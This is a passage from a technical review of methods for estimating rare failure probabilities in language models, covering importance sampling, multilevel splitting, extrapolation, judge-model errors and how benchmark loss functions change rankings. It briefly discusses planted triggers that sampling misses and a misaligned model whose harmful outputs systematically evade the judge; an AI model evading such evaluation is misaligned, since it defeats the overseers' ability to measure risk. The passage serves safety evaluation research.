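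Whether this spoils the estimate depends on the event. Suppose each of 512 coordinates is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. The coordinates are already white, but no Gaussian draw matches a possible outcome. The probability that at least 310 of them are +1 is 1.04 × 10⁻⁶. The Gaussian approximation puts the boundary at distance 4.77 and gives 9.1 × 10⁻⁷, which is 13% too low. For the event that the first coordinate exceeds 1.5, the same approximation gives 6.7%, although the true probability is 0. The approximation works for an event that adds up many small contributions but fails for one that depends on which exact values are possible.

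A network can contain events of the second kind. In an example from the Alignment Research Center, a first layer outputs x and h(x), where h is a complicated yes-or-no function, and a second layer recomputes h(x) and checks whether the two answers agree. They always agree, but an approximation that doesn't capture the structure of h treats them as independent fair coin flips and predicts a mismatch half the time.

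Restricting the approximation to activations that real inputs produce would avoid this error, but the Alignment Research Center argues that it creates another. Suppose a function with N possible inputs is equally likely to have one failing input or none, and finding out which is computationally infeasible. A sensible estimate of its failure probability is 1/(2N). A distribution over real activations corresponds to some distribution over inputs, so it can give a positive estimate only if it includes a failing input, which nobody can find. The Center concludes that estimates should perhaps come from summary properties such as means and covariances, without a distribution that can be sampled.

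Parulekar and Liu fit their prior to activations from the benchmark's inputs, so the points are near real activations but are not guaranteed to be real themselves. They recommend checking the estimates against actual inputs. When GA-AMLS reaches the target's region, a developer still has no text to read or run. But training can use failing activations directly. Latent adversarial training searches for changes to a model's activations that cause bad behaviour, and trains the model to behave well despite them. The Alignment Research Center compares this to sampling real activations with Gaussian noise added.

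Not needing real texts is also the main attraction of these methods. The Alignment Research Center imagines a detector that reports a catastrophe only when an action is too large in 20 directions at once. If each of these events has probability 1/100 and they are independent, the probability of a report is 10⁻⁴⁰. No one has to find an example to calculate this, because the individual events are common enough to measure.

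A planted trigger has no such pieces. Suppose one network outputs the target only after a specific pair of tokens, with probability 10⁻⁶, and another only after a specific triple, with probability 10⁻⁹. Both produce the same activations until the trigger is complete. A sample of 65,536 inputs will contain neither trigger about 94% of the time. In those cases, QLD and GA-AMLS will give both networks the same estimate, apart from random variation, even though the first fails a thousand times as often as the second.

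## What changes when the model's output is itself random?

Wu and Hilton's models always give the same output for the same input. A chatbot's answers to the same prompt usually vary, so a prompt that gets a harmless answer once may get a harmful one the next time.

Let Q(x) be the probability that the model's answer to prompt x is a failure. If prompts come from a distribution D, the overall failure probability is

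P(failure) = Σₓ D(x) Q(x).

In Wu and Hilton's setting, Q(x) is always 0 or 1. Most of the newer work fixes a prompt and estimates Q(x). In deployed systems, both the prompt and the output are random, and the overall failure probability doesn't show how much each contributes. A failure probability of 10⁻⁶ could mean that every prompt fails once in a million answers, or that one prompt in a million fails every time. Studying a single prompt closely could reveal the first problem but would almost certainly miss the second.

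Random answers still fit the engineers' framework in principle. A computer uses a random number to pick each token, so a 100-token answer is a fixed function of the prompt and 100 random numbers, which an engineer could turn into Gaussian variables. But this is again a step function, and a small change to the first number can change the first token and then the whole answer. Researchers therefore work with the probabilities of answers.

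### Exact probabilities and unstable weights

The model computes the probability of each token given the earlier ones, so the probability of a whole answer y = (y₁, …, y_T) is

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_T₋₁).

For a language model, p is the distribution that the deployed system samples from, as long as the settings are the same. Engineers seldom know their distributions this well. They fit their distribution for the wind to a limited record, and it may be wrong in the tail. Researchers can also stop a language model's answer at any point and draw a new ending from exactly the right distribution. If they sample from an altered model q instead, they can compute the importance weight p(y | x)/q(y | x) for every answer.

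This weight is a product of one ratio per token, which makes it unstable for long answers. Suppose a failure depends only on the first token, and the original model generates the failing token with probability 10⁻⁶. An altered model generates it half the time and is otherwise identical. Every failing draw from the altered model has weight 2 × 10⁻⁶, and 100 draws estimate the original failure probability with a relative standard error of 10%.

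Now give the altered model a side effect. At every later position, it picks a word from some harmless group with probability 0.2, while the original does so with probability 0.1. The average squared weight for one such token is

0.1²/0.2 + 0.9²/0.8 = 1.0625.

Over T later tokens this becomes 1.0625ᵀ, and the relative variance of a single draw is 2 · 1.0625ᵀ − 1.

| Later tokens | Draws for a 10% error |
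|---|---|
| 0 | 100 |
| 10 | 270 |
| 50 | 4,000 |
| 100 | 86,000 |
| 200 | 37 million |
| 300 | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |

Plain sampling needs 10⁸ draws at any length. At 300 tokens the altered model needs even more, although half its draws fail. At 200 tokens, a typical failing draw has about 1/7,000 of the average weight, so most small samples also give an estimate that is far too low.

Design-point sampling has the same weakness when its draws spread too widely in every direction. For text, changing only the tokens that matter for the failure guards against this.

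### Sampling from altered models

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, tested five safety-trained models on 313 harmful requests. A separate judge model scored each answer for harmfulness. With one greedy answer per request, between 0.3% and 16.6% of requests got a harmful answer, depending on the model. With 10,000 random answers per request, between 17.9% and 99.5% got at least one.

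To estimate these probabilities with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues made altered versions of each model that give harmful answers more often, sampled from those, and reweighted the samples. To limit the growth of the weights, they could blend the altered model's token probabilities with the original's. They could also switch back to the original model after a set number of tokens, which makes the probability ratio exactly 1 for every later token.

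With 1,000 draws per request, the estimates mostly agreed with those from 10,000 direct samples. Angell and colleagues report that they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall and estimated probabilities of around 10⁻⁴ from 500 draws. They found similar reductions for two other behaviours, flattering the user and making things up.

The direct samples can check these estimates only down to about 10⁻⁴, where the reference value comes from one harmful answer in 10,000. Angell and colleagues excluded requests with no harmful answers from this comparison, but they report much smaller estimates, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹². An unbiased estimate that can't be negative will exceed ten times the true value at most 10% of the time, but there is no similar limit on how often it falls far below that value. An estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² is therefore fair evidence that the probability isn't much smaller,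 but weak evidence that it isn't much larger.

A stricter test is whether the altered model fails in the same ways as the original. For *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) drew 50 million answers to each of 20 prompts from a small model and found failures by matching text patterns, such as a particular swear word. The failures in their 21 tasks have probabilities from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹. They compared each sampler's failing answers with the original model's using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities two distributions give the same answer. It is 0 when the distributions are identical.

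On one task with a failure probability of 5.6 × 10⁻⁵, a sampler that used a specially chosen system prompt had a divergence of 25.1. Importance sampling needs roughly e^D draws for a divergence of D, according to a result by Chatterjee and Diaconis, so this sampler would need about 8 × 10¹⁰. Plain sampling would need 1.8 million for a 10% error. A model fine-tuned on real failures had a divergence of 3.1, or about 22 draws, but building it took 3.7 million model runs, more than plain sampling needs for the whole estimate.

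Xun and colleagues reduced the divergence of every method they tried handing answers back to the original model with, but they found no method that was both faithful and used little compute. Every method did worse on two behaviours that require a judge, where answers ran up to 2,048 tokens, partly because divergence adds up over tokens.

The rarest events with independent references are in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026). They train the altered model with a graded signal that needs no examples of failure, and they tested it on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 10⁻⁹. For events below 10⁻⁷ on GPT-2 Small, 128 draws per estimate gave an average 95th-percentile error of 1.2 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 16. On their most easily verified events, with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, the method was on average over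 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included. Altered models can therefore work for probabilities far below 10⁻⁴, at least for small models and failures that a program can check.

### A Markov chain over whole answers

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, avoid the product of ratios altogether. They give each answer a score φ(y) and sample from tilted distributions

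p_λ(y) = p(y) · exp(λφ(y)) / Z(λ),

where a larger λ favours higher scores. MHIS samples random inputs from a distribution of the same form. Here, the chain cuts the current answer at a random point and lets the model write a new ending. For answers of fixed length, it accepts the new answer y′ with probability

min(1, exp(λ(φ(y′) − φ(y)))).

The model's probabilities cancel because the new ending comes from the model itself. The chain therefore needs only the model's text and a score, so it would also work on a model that outsiders can use but not inspect.

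The constants Z(λ) are unknown. Dorman and colleagues run the chain at ten tilt strengths in each direction, so that neighbouring distributions overlap, and solve for all the constants together. They then combine the samples into one estimate of the original distribution. The weights used to combine them depend only on φ and the constants, so they contain no product over tokens.

Dorman and colleagues used a test model with 8 million parameters that writes children's stories. They generated 100-token continuations from one fixed prompt and scored them with a readability formula based on word and sentence length. They compared the chain with about 4.2 million direct samples, using the same number of generated tokens for both. The chain reached scores that never appeared in the direct samples, with densities orders of magnitude lower. In conference slides with the same title as the paper, Dorman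 (2026) reports a 10⁸-fold improvement over direct sampling.

However, 4.2 million samples are only enough to check probabilities down to about one in a million, so there is no independent estimate to compare with the part of the curve behind the largest claimed gains. Doubling the length of the chains changed some tail estimates by nearly 100%. Dorman and colleagues conclude that these estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude.

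Yang and colleagues, who propose a competing method, ran the chain on events with known probabilities and got no hits on those with probabilities below about 10⁻⁵. They attribute this to the chain's local changes, which rarely find isolated kinds of failure. Dorman and colleagues themselves say that behaviours with a score of zero almost everywhere need a smoother substitute score. The same need for a graded signal limits search over inputs.

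A score can also lead the chain to outputs that the score's designers didn't intend. Some of the "hardest to read" stories repeated the syllable "ru" more than 50 times, which the formula treats as one extremely long word.

### Predicting how an unfinished answer will end

The ideal guide for a sampler would be ψ(y₁, …, y_t), the probability that an answer with this beginning ends in failure. Someone who knew ψ could draw each token from

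q(y_t | y₁, …, y_t₋₁) = p(y_t | y₁, …, y_t₋₁) · ψ(y₁, …, y_t) / ψ(y₁, …, y_t₋₁).

Multiplying these over the whole answer cancels every ψ except the first, which is the failure probability, and the last, which is 1 for a failure. Every draw would fail, and every weight would equal the failure probability. But Yang and colleagues point out that computing ψ before the first token already means solving the original problem.

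An approximation can still help. In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024), Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues train a "twist function" to approximate ψ up to a constant factor. They generate many answers in parallel, regularly copying promising ones and dropping others. The weights correct for this, so a poor twist makes the estimate noisier without biasing it.

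Training a twist for a yes-or-no event requires examples of failure, which are missing here. In *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Wu, Summa and Zheng (2026) therefore borrow the idea of multilevel splitting, training the twist first on answers with a moderate classifier score and then on answers with progressively higher scores. Xun and colleagues note that the paper evaluates the method mainly by the error of its estimated probabilities. They left the method out of their benchmark because it needs a graded score, which they argue most real failures don't have.

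*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models (2026)* also adapts subset simulation. Its method collects pairs of prompts and answers at increasing levels of severity, and it depends on a graded score in the same way.

In their later paper on weighted ensembles, Liu and colleagues tested Angell and colleagues' method and ordinary twisted sampling, which lacks the multiple levels. The event was a toxic story, with a probability estimated at 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ from about a million direct samples. Each method had 14,336 samples per run, and most experiments were repeated with 40 random seeds.

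| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Twisted sampling | 1.37 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.31 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Altered model | 1.67 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.72 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Weighted ensemble | 1.29 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.00 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Plain sampling (calculated) | 1.24 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.94 × 10⁻⁵ |

The average estimates from twisted sampling and the altered model look good, but both varied more between runs than plain sampling would have. They returned zero in about one run in eight or nine, compared with 84% of runs for plain sampling. Their wide spread comes from occasional estimates that are much too high. The test covered only one prompt and was run by the developers of a rival method, but it shows that a method can produce many failures and still estimate their probability poorly.

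The weighted ensemble draws every token from the original model, so it also avoids the product of ratios. At intervals, it groups unfinished answers by their activations or scores, gives each group an equal share of the remaining samples, and adjusts the weights to match. Here it needed about half as many samples as plain sampling, a modest gain at this level of rarity.

### Extrapolating to events nobody sampled

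Another approach is to measure a more common event and extrapolate. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri mix a model's logits with those of a less safe variant in varying proportions, where α = 0 is the variant and α = 1 is the original. They measure how often each mixture complies with a harmful request. The logarithm of this rate was roughly linear in α once the rate was below 50%, so they fit a line and extend it to α = 1.

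They took requests for which the original model never complied in 100 answers and tried to predict which would produce at least one compliant answer in 100,000. Their method separated the two groups as well as plain sampling did with up to 30 times as many answers. This tests how well the method ranks requests at rates down to about 10⁻⁵, but not whether its probabilities are accurate. Their method also beat importance sampling, but the importance sampling they tested drew answers directly from the less safe variant, without the blending and handing back that Angell and colleagues use.

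Pernice and Aranguri say that the straight line is an empirical finding and may not hold elsewhere. It would fail if a model had two ways of complying and the rate of one fell faster than the rate of the other. Suppose the two rates are 0.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ᵅ and 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻²ᵅ. With 100 answers per mixture, only the first would be common enough to measure, and the line would predict a rate of 5 × 10⁻¹¹ for the original model. The true rate would be 10⁻⁶, with almost all of it coming from the second.

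Jones and colleagues extrapolate over prompts instead. If F(τ) is the fraction of prompts with Q(x) at or below τ, the probability that at least one of n independent prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

If one prompt in 10,000 exceeds τ, the chance that at least one of 10,000 prompts does so is 63%. An evaluation set of 1,000 prompts will probably contain no such prompt. Extreme value theory provides standard shapes for the upper tail of a distribution. Jones and colleagues fit such a shape to the riskiest prompts they observed and extend it to rarer ones. They report useful forecasts for up to about a thousand times as many queries as they evaluated.

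Angell and colleagues note that Jones and colleagues avoided the computation needed for sampling by using the probability of one fixed, handwritten answer as a proxy for Q(x). The model can compute that probability exactly, however small it is, but the proxy leaves out every other harmful answer.

Jones and colleagues tested changes in the number of queries, but not in their type. They warn that attackers may adapt their queries and that people may start using a model in new ways. Angell and colleagues' forecasts for unseen prompts have a similar limitation. They made 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests and randomly assigned 30% of them to the evaluation set, so nearly every request had rewordings both inside and outside that set. Some rewordings changed the estimated probability of harm by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for a single prompt is a poor guide to how a deployed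 model will behave.

### What the judge's mistakes do to a small probability

A calculation settles whether a tower has failed, but the judge of a harmful answer is usually another language model, and it makes mistakes. If it catches a fraction s of real failures and wrongly flags a fraction r of harmless answers, the measured rate is

s·p + r·(1 − p).

If the true probability of failure is p = 10⁻⁶ and the judge catches every failure but wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, the measured rate is about 10⁻³. That is a thousand times too high, and only about one in 1,000 flagged answers is a real failure. A perfect sampling method would give the same wrong number, because it would estimate how often the judge flags an answer rather than how often the model fails.

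Missed failures distort the estimate less. A judge that catches only half of them halves the estimate, which matters little when other errors change it by factors of ten. The exception, which Angell and colleagues mention, is a capable misaligned model whose harmful behaviour systematically evades the judge.

To keep the error from false positives below 10% at p = 10⁻⁶, the judge's false positive rate r must be below 10⁻⁷. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30 million harmless answers, correctly labelled by some other means, with no false positives from the judge. Checking the judge directly is therefore about as much work as the plain sampling that the faster methods are meant to replace.

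Judges can be very reliable on easy cases. Olmo-3-7B, one of Angell and colleagues' models, had no flagged answers for about 257 of the 313 requests, or about 2.6 million answers without a false positive. But the false positive rate probably varies with the request, and an answer that discusses a dangerous subject responsibly is easier to misjudge than a plain refusal.

This is another reason to doubt the estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹². If it were correct, the judge would wrongly flag fewer than one in 200 billion of that model's answers to the request. More likely, the altered model seldom produced the harmless answers that the judge gets wrong, or did not produce some of the original's real failures.

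Reading the flagged answers takes much less work than testing the judge on millions of harmless ones. In importance sampling, a few answers often account for most of the total weight, so a person can start with those and discard the false positives. This review corrects only the answers in the sample, and can't recover failures that the judge missed or that the altered model never wrote.

Changing the definition of failure causes a similar problem. Liu and colleagues collected samples for one toxicity threshold, then lowered the threshold and reused them. The event's probability rose from 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ to 2.9 × 10⁻⁴, but the estimates from twisted sampling and the altered model were about 60% too low, because both methods had mainly sampled the more extreme stories that met the original threshold. Estimates from weighted ensembles guided by activations were off by no more than about 2%. A developer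 who expects to correct the judge later therefore has a reason to keep samples from the original model, even if they contain fewer failures.

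## Which rules for comparing estimators carry over, and which mislead?

To compare estimators fairly, engineers usually keep some problems out of tuning, calculate accurate reference values, express errors on the scale of the reliability index, repeat each run with new random numbers, and count evaluations of the limit-state function g. Held-back problems and accurate reference values matter just as much for language model outputs. The other three practices suit engineering problems, but on language models they can make a bad estimate look good or a method that needs a lot of computation look efficient.

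### Problems held back from tuning

If developers tune a method on the problems later used to score it, they learn little about how it performs on other problems. TNO prevented this in its 2019 challenge by keeping the limit-state functions on its own servers, which participants queried remotely. Only TNO's team knew the problems until it announced the results. According to TNO's *Results*, the organisers then published every function and reference solution, so the same problems can't serve as a secret test again.

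Wu and Hilton's split between development and test distributions follows the same principle, and Parulekar and Liu kept the split for GA-AMLS, their version of multilevel splitting on activations. They also chose the method's settings on 100 targets with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³, which plain sampling can check with little compute. A developer with a new model could choose settings the same way without knowing the rare probabilities.

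The published losses, where lower is better, show no sign of overtuning. On the one-, two- and four-layer models, GA-AMLS averaged 17.9, 80.1 and 41.0 on the four development distributions and 16.7, 21.5 and 14.2 on the four held-out ones. But the held-out losses are lower mostly because hex, the hardest distribution for GA-AMLS on all three models, is in the development half. Four distributions are too few to ensure that the held-out half includes one as hard.

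TNO's server wouldn't work for most language model methods, because these methods need the network's weights or activations as well as its outputs. Organisers could still keep the input distributions and target tokens secret.

To avoid choosing the analysis after seeing the results, Yeh fixed the hypotheses, tests and error measures about 33 hours before the first main run, and recorded 13 later changes with dates. The main hypothesis was that a hybrid search method would choose evaluation points better than its rivals. In 110 comparisons of accuracy, it won 6, tied 64 and lost 40. The record was internal, so readers have to trust it, but it made it hard to replace a disappointing result with a more flattering comparison. Fixing the analysis in advance does not depend on Gaussian inputs.

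### How well the right answer is known

Moustapha and colleagues computed most of their reference values to a relative error of 1%, and Yeh computed his to about 0.1%. The language model benchmark can't match this precision for its rarest targets. Its reference values come from 2³² random inputs, so their relative error at probability p is about 1/√(2³²p).

| True probability | Expected hits | Relative error of the reference |
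|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 42,950 | 0.5% |
| 10⁻⁷ | 429 | 4.8% |
| 10⁻⁸ | 43 | 15% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 4.3 | 48% |

An error of 48% is small compared with the estimators' own errors, which are often a factor of ten or more. It can still matter when two methods perform similarly or when a score gives extra weight to the rarest targets.

Near the cut-off, the reference probabilities are probably also too high on average. Wu and Hilton chose targets by their observed frequency, and a frequency of at least 10⁻⁹ means at least five hits. A token with a true probability of 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ gets that many about 7% of the time and then enters the benchmark with a reference more than twice its true value. Tokens with true probabilities just above the cut-off are left out if they happen to get fewer than five hits. Estimating the references from a second sample, drawn after choosing the targets, would remove this bias.

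Parulekar and Liu repeated their comparison without targets that had fewer than 20 hits, and again without those that had fewer than 50. These filters limit the reference error to about 22% and 14%, respectively. The averages below pool all remaining targets and are calculated from the losses Parulekar and Liu report for each range of hits. The loss treats overestimates and underestimates alike.

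| Layers | All targets: QLD | All targets: GA-AMLS | 20+ hits: QLD | 20+ hits: GA-AMLS | 50+ hits: QLD | 50+ hits: GA-AMLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67 | 17 | 45 | 17 | 37 | 17 |
| 2 | 53 | 40 | 38 | 45 | 31 | 51 |
| 4 | 47 | 21 | 34 | 22 | 27 | 23 |

On the two-layer model, the filter reverses the ranking and puts QLD, the method that recombines parts of activations, ahead. On the four-layer model, it removes most of GA-AMLS's lead.

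Removing targets with few hits favors QLD mainly because it removes the rarest targets, where QLD's overestimates are largest, rather than because it reduces noise. The remaining benchmark gives more weight to common targets. On two-layer targets with at least 2,000 hits, GA-AMLS had an average loss of 89, compared with 15 for QLD. GA-AMLS did better on all three models for targets with 50 to 200 hits, which are rare but have fairly reliable references, so its advantage on rare targets is real. The overall ranking depends on how many rare targets the benchmark includes.

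### The reliability index as a measure of error

TNO compared the submitted answers with its references as reliability indices, and Moustapha and colleagues measure error as

|β̂ − β| / β,

where β̂ is the estimated index. When they rank strategies by number of evaluations, they put any run with an error above 5% in last place.

This scale makes sense for a designer. For the steel bar, a 5% error in the index corresponds to only 5 kilonewtons of strength, on an average margin of 100. A designer may need almost the same bar for a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ as for one of 10⁻⁵.

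For a language model, the β scale makes errors that matter look small. A probability of 10⁻⁹ corresponds to β = 6.00 and one of 10⁻⁸ to β = 5.61, so overestimating the probability tenfold produces an error of only 6.4% in β. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that overestimate means predicting 25 failures a day instead of two or three.

The distortion grows as events become rarer. In the far tail, ln P is roughly −β²/2, so a relative error ε in β changes the probability by a factor of about exp(β²ε). At β = 3, estimates can be off by a factor of about 1.6 and still pass the 5% threshold. At β = 6, where the true value is about 10⁻⁹, any estimate between 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ and 6.1 × 10⁻⁹ passes, a fortyfold range. Most of the engineers' problems have β below 3.6, where the threshold is reasonably strict. On the language model benchmark, it would be most lenient for the rarest targets.

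Ordinary relative error, |q − p|/p for a reference p and an estimate q, is instead too lenient on underestimates. Their error can't exceed 100%, so an estimate of zero gets the same score as an estimate of twice p. A method that always returned zero would score better than one that usually returned three times p.

### Repeating a run

Moustapha and colleagues repeated nearly every analysis 15 times, because a method that starts from random points may succeed once and fail the next time. Repetition is just as necessary for some language model methods. In one version of Liu and colleagues' weighted ensemble, the average estimate over 40 runs was 7.85 × 10⁻⁵, 13% below the reference of 9.06 × 10⁻⁵. But the standard deviation between runs was 1.81 × 10⁻⁴, twice the reference. A developer running it once could expect an error much larger than 13%, and even the average is too uncertain to show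 whether the method is biased. Liu and colleagues also report how often each version returned zero, which an average doesn't show.

Close agreement between repeated runs of QLD or GA-AMLS does not show that their estimates are accurate. In Parulekar and Liu's test on 264 targets, differences between runs explained at most 1.2% of the variance in log error for either method. Most of these targets covered the whole range of probabilities, and 24 were included because GA-AMLS had badly underestimated them.

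| Standard deviation of the base-10 logarithm | GA-AMLS | QLD |
|---|---|---|
| Between runs on one target (median) | 0.00–0.10 | At most 0.04 |
| Of the average error between targets | 0.7–3.1 | 0.6–1.8 |

A spread of 0.10 is a factor of 1.26, and a spread of 3.1 is a factor of more than 1,000. Five runs of GA-AMLS with a spread of 0.10 would give a 95% confidence interval of about a third on either side of the estimate. That interval would measure only the variation caused by the method's random numbers, not its main error, which is nearly the same in every run.

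Because the main error varies from target to target, a given amount of computing is better used on new targets than on repeat runs of the same ones. Describing this error also takes two numbers, the average bias and the spread between targets. A developer who discovers that every estimate is 50 times too high can divide by 50, but no single correction helps if some are 50 times too high and others 50 times too low. QLD has a strong upward bias, while GA-AMLS is closer to the truth on average but varies more between targets.

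None of this applies to ITGIS and MHIS, the two methods that search over tokens, because Parulekar and Liu's repeated runs didn't include them. Both methods' errors depend largely on whether a run happens to find a failing input, so they could vary a lot between runs.

### What counts as cost

TNO's *Challenge problems* limits each problem in its first set to 10,000 evaluations of the limit-state function g. Yeh also measures computation by the number of evaluations, on the stated assumption that evaluating g takes far more time than everything else. That assumption holds when g is a long simulation of a tower.

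Wu and Hilton's budget of about 65,536 model calls has the same form. QLD and GA-AMLS each use activations from 65,536 inputs, so all four methods use about the same number of calls for one target. But QLD and GA-AMLS reuse those inputs for every target, while ITGIS and MHIS start again each time. For 256 targets, ITGIS and MHIS each need about 17 million calls, and QLD and GA-AMLS each still need 65,536.

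The count of model calls also leaves out all computation after the activations are stored. For a target with probability 10⁻⁹, the moves in GA-AMLS require about 2,000 × 900 × 23, or 41 million, evaluations of the model's last step, none of which counts as a model call. Parulekar and Liu measured the time and amount of arithmetic for one target, and the times are for the two-layer model.

| Method | Median time | Arithmetic operations |
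|---|---|---|
| QLD | 1.33 seconds | 3.3 × 10¹² |
| ITGIS | 72 seconds | 2.3 × 10¹³ |
| MHIS | 132 seconds | 6.9 × 10¹³ |
| GA-AMLS | 408 seconds | 2.7–3.4 × 10¹⁵ |

The budgets were therefore not matched in time or arithmetic. GA-AMLS took three to six times as long as the search methods and used roughly 40 to 150 times as many operations. Part of the difference between the search methods comes from how operations were counted, because the count for ITGIS leaves out the backward passes that compute its gradients. The counts for QLD and GA-AMLS leave out the computation needed to collect the activations. This is negligible when shared across 256 targets, but for a single target it would bring QLD's total to about the ITGIS figure.

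Estimators can be compared with plain sampling that uses the same amount of computation. If the ITGIS figure covers about 65,536 forward passes, one pass takes about 3.5 × 10⁸ operations, and one GA-AMLS estimate uses as many operations as running the model on 8 to 10 million random inputs. At a probability of 10⁻⁵, that many inputs give an error of about 11%, far lower than GA-AMLS usually achieves. At 10⁻⁹, they would almost certainly contain no hit, so GA-AMLS is useful there.

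The same random sample can also be used for every target. Running GA-AMLS on 256 targets takes about half as many operations as the 4.3 billion runs used to estimate the reference probabilities. This comparison is specific to small models, where the last step accounts for a large share of the computation. Each additional layer adds computation for every random input but not for GA-AMLS's moves.

### The Itakura–Saito loss and the fitted correction

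To rank estimators, someone has to turn thousands of errors into one number. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss,

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1,

where p is the reference and q the estimate. It is zero when q = p and depends only on their ratio, so an error of a given factor costs the same at 10⁻⁵ as at 10⁻⁹. For a tenfold overestimate, p/q = 0.1 and the loss is 0.1 + 2.303 − 1 = 1.40. For a tenfold underestimate, p/q = 10 and the loss is 10 − 2.303 − 1 = 6.70, almost five times as much. For errors of a factor of 1,000, the losses are 5.9 and 992.

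A forecaster who is uncertain about p also minimizes the expected loss by reporting its mean. If p is equally likely to be 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁹, the best q is about 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is also the number to use for predicting how many failures will occur. The expected squared error of the logarithm, a common alternative, is lowest at 10⁻⁷, which would predict a fiftieth as many failures.

When the estimate is zero, the loss is infinite, and a single zero would make a method's average infinite. Wu and Hilton therefore replaced each estimate x by

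axᶜ + b

before scoring it. They fitted a, b and c separately for each method and setting to make the loss as small as possible. The constant b turns zeros into positive numbers, a removes a consistent bias, and c stretches or compresses the estimates on a logarithmic scale. To correct one target, the fit used the true probabilities of the other targets in the same setting but not its own.

This procedure is a reasonable way to test whether a method's raw output contains information about the probabilities. A method whose estimates are always exactly 50 times too high gets a perfect score. But Parulekar and Liu object that a developer facing a new model doesn't have the true probabilities of hundreds of similar rare events, so they can't make the correction and would have to act on the uncorrected estimate.

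### A loss that stays finite

Parulekar and Liu replaced the correction with the Shifted-Power Bregman loss,

p^(α−2−γ) · ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, with t running from p to q.

The integral adds up the distance between t and the true value p as t moves from p to the estimate q. The factor (t + ε)^(−α) gives small values of t more weight, so a larger α penalizes underestimates more. The shift ε keeps the loss finite at q = 0. When γ = 0, the factor in front of the integral makes the loss depend almost entirely on the ratio of q to p, and a positive γ gives rarer targets more weight.

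With α = 2 and no shift or extra weight, this is exactly the Itakura–Saito loss. With α = 1.5, it becomes

2(√(q/p) + √(p/q) − 2),

which doesn't change when p and q swap places. A tenfold error in either direction costs 2.96, and a thousandfold error costs 59.

Keeping the loss finite requires choosing how heavily to penalize an estimate of zero. With α = 1.5, Parulekar and Liu set ε to 3.5 × 10⁻¹². An estimate of zero then has a loss of about 3,400 if the true probability is 10⁻⁵ but only 30 if it is 10⁻⁹, the same loss as an overestimate by a factor of about 290. The loss is meant to expose methods that return zero, but on the rarest targets zero scores better than QLD. For targets with 5 to 19 reference hits, QLD had average losses between 95 and 139, depending on the model, while answering zero for all of them would have given a loss between 33 and 69 per target.

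Parulekar and Liu varied ε over four orders of magnitude. With α = 1.5, GA-AMLS stayed ahead on the one- and four-layer models at every ε, but the losses of ITGIS and MHIS fell steeply as ε grew. The size of the gap between search and activation methods therefore depends partly on the ε the scorer chooses.

They also describe their loss as proper, meaning that an honest estimate gets the best expected score. The exact probability does always score best. For an uncertain forecaster, however, the factor in front depends on the unknown p and shifts the best answer to

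q = E[p^(α−1)] / E[p^(α−2)],

taking γ = 0 and ignoring the shift. With α = 2, this is the mean. With α = 1.5, the forecaster who is torn between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ should report 10⁻⁷. The symmetric version therefore shares the drawback of squared log error, and rewards a forecast that would be a bad guide to the number of failures.

### How the ranking reverses

The table gives Parulekar and Liu's average losses for the same estimates under two values of α. Each average weights the eight distributions equally. Only losses with the same α can be compared.

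| Layers | QLD, α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | QLD, α = 2 | GA-AMLS, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67.3 | 17.3 | 7.9 | 670 |
| 2 | 53.7 | 50.8 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| 4 | 47.0 | 27.6 | 857 | 4,547 |

GA-AMLS has the lower loss in 20 of the 24 combinations of model and distribution when α = 1.5, but QLD has the lower loss in all 24 when α = 2.

The reversal happens because the two methods make different kinds of error. On the colon distribution, QLD's losses with α = 2 are between 4 and 5.5, which corresponds to typical overestimates by a factor of roughly 170 to 550. These losses are small because the loss for an overestimate grows only with the logarithm of the factor. GA-AMLS is usually much closer, but a single estimate that is a million times too low can add more loss than all of QLD's errors on a distribution combined.

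A few bad cases can also determine the averages. On the two-layer model with α = 1.5, GA-AMLS and QLD nearly tie only because of hex. Without it, GA-AMLS averages 19 and QLD averages 52.

Engineers have seen milder reversals. Moustapha and colleagues found that one pair of rules for choosing points and stopping ranked best by number of evaluations, and a different pair ranked best by accuracy. They concluded that no strategy was best on every measure, though the top-ranked strategies used the same type of surrogate and the same sampling method.

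Neither set of language model averages shows that the methods are useful in absolute terms. If the targets are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, a constant guess of 10⁻⁷ would score about 4.6 with α = 1.5, and a constant guess of 10⁻⁶ would score about 2.4 with α = 2. Both are better than every average in the table. The comparison somewhat favors the constant, because choosing it requires knowing that all targets lie between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. A constant also can't tell a common target from a rare one. Still, the comparison shows how large the uncorrected errors are. Wu and Hilton included a constant guess in their comparison, and any later ranking should too.

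### Why the order changed after 2024

The search methods did better than QLD in Wu and Hilton's comparison but worse in Parulekar and Liu's. The loss function, the fitted correction and the QLD code all changed between the two comparisons.

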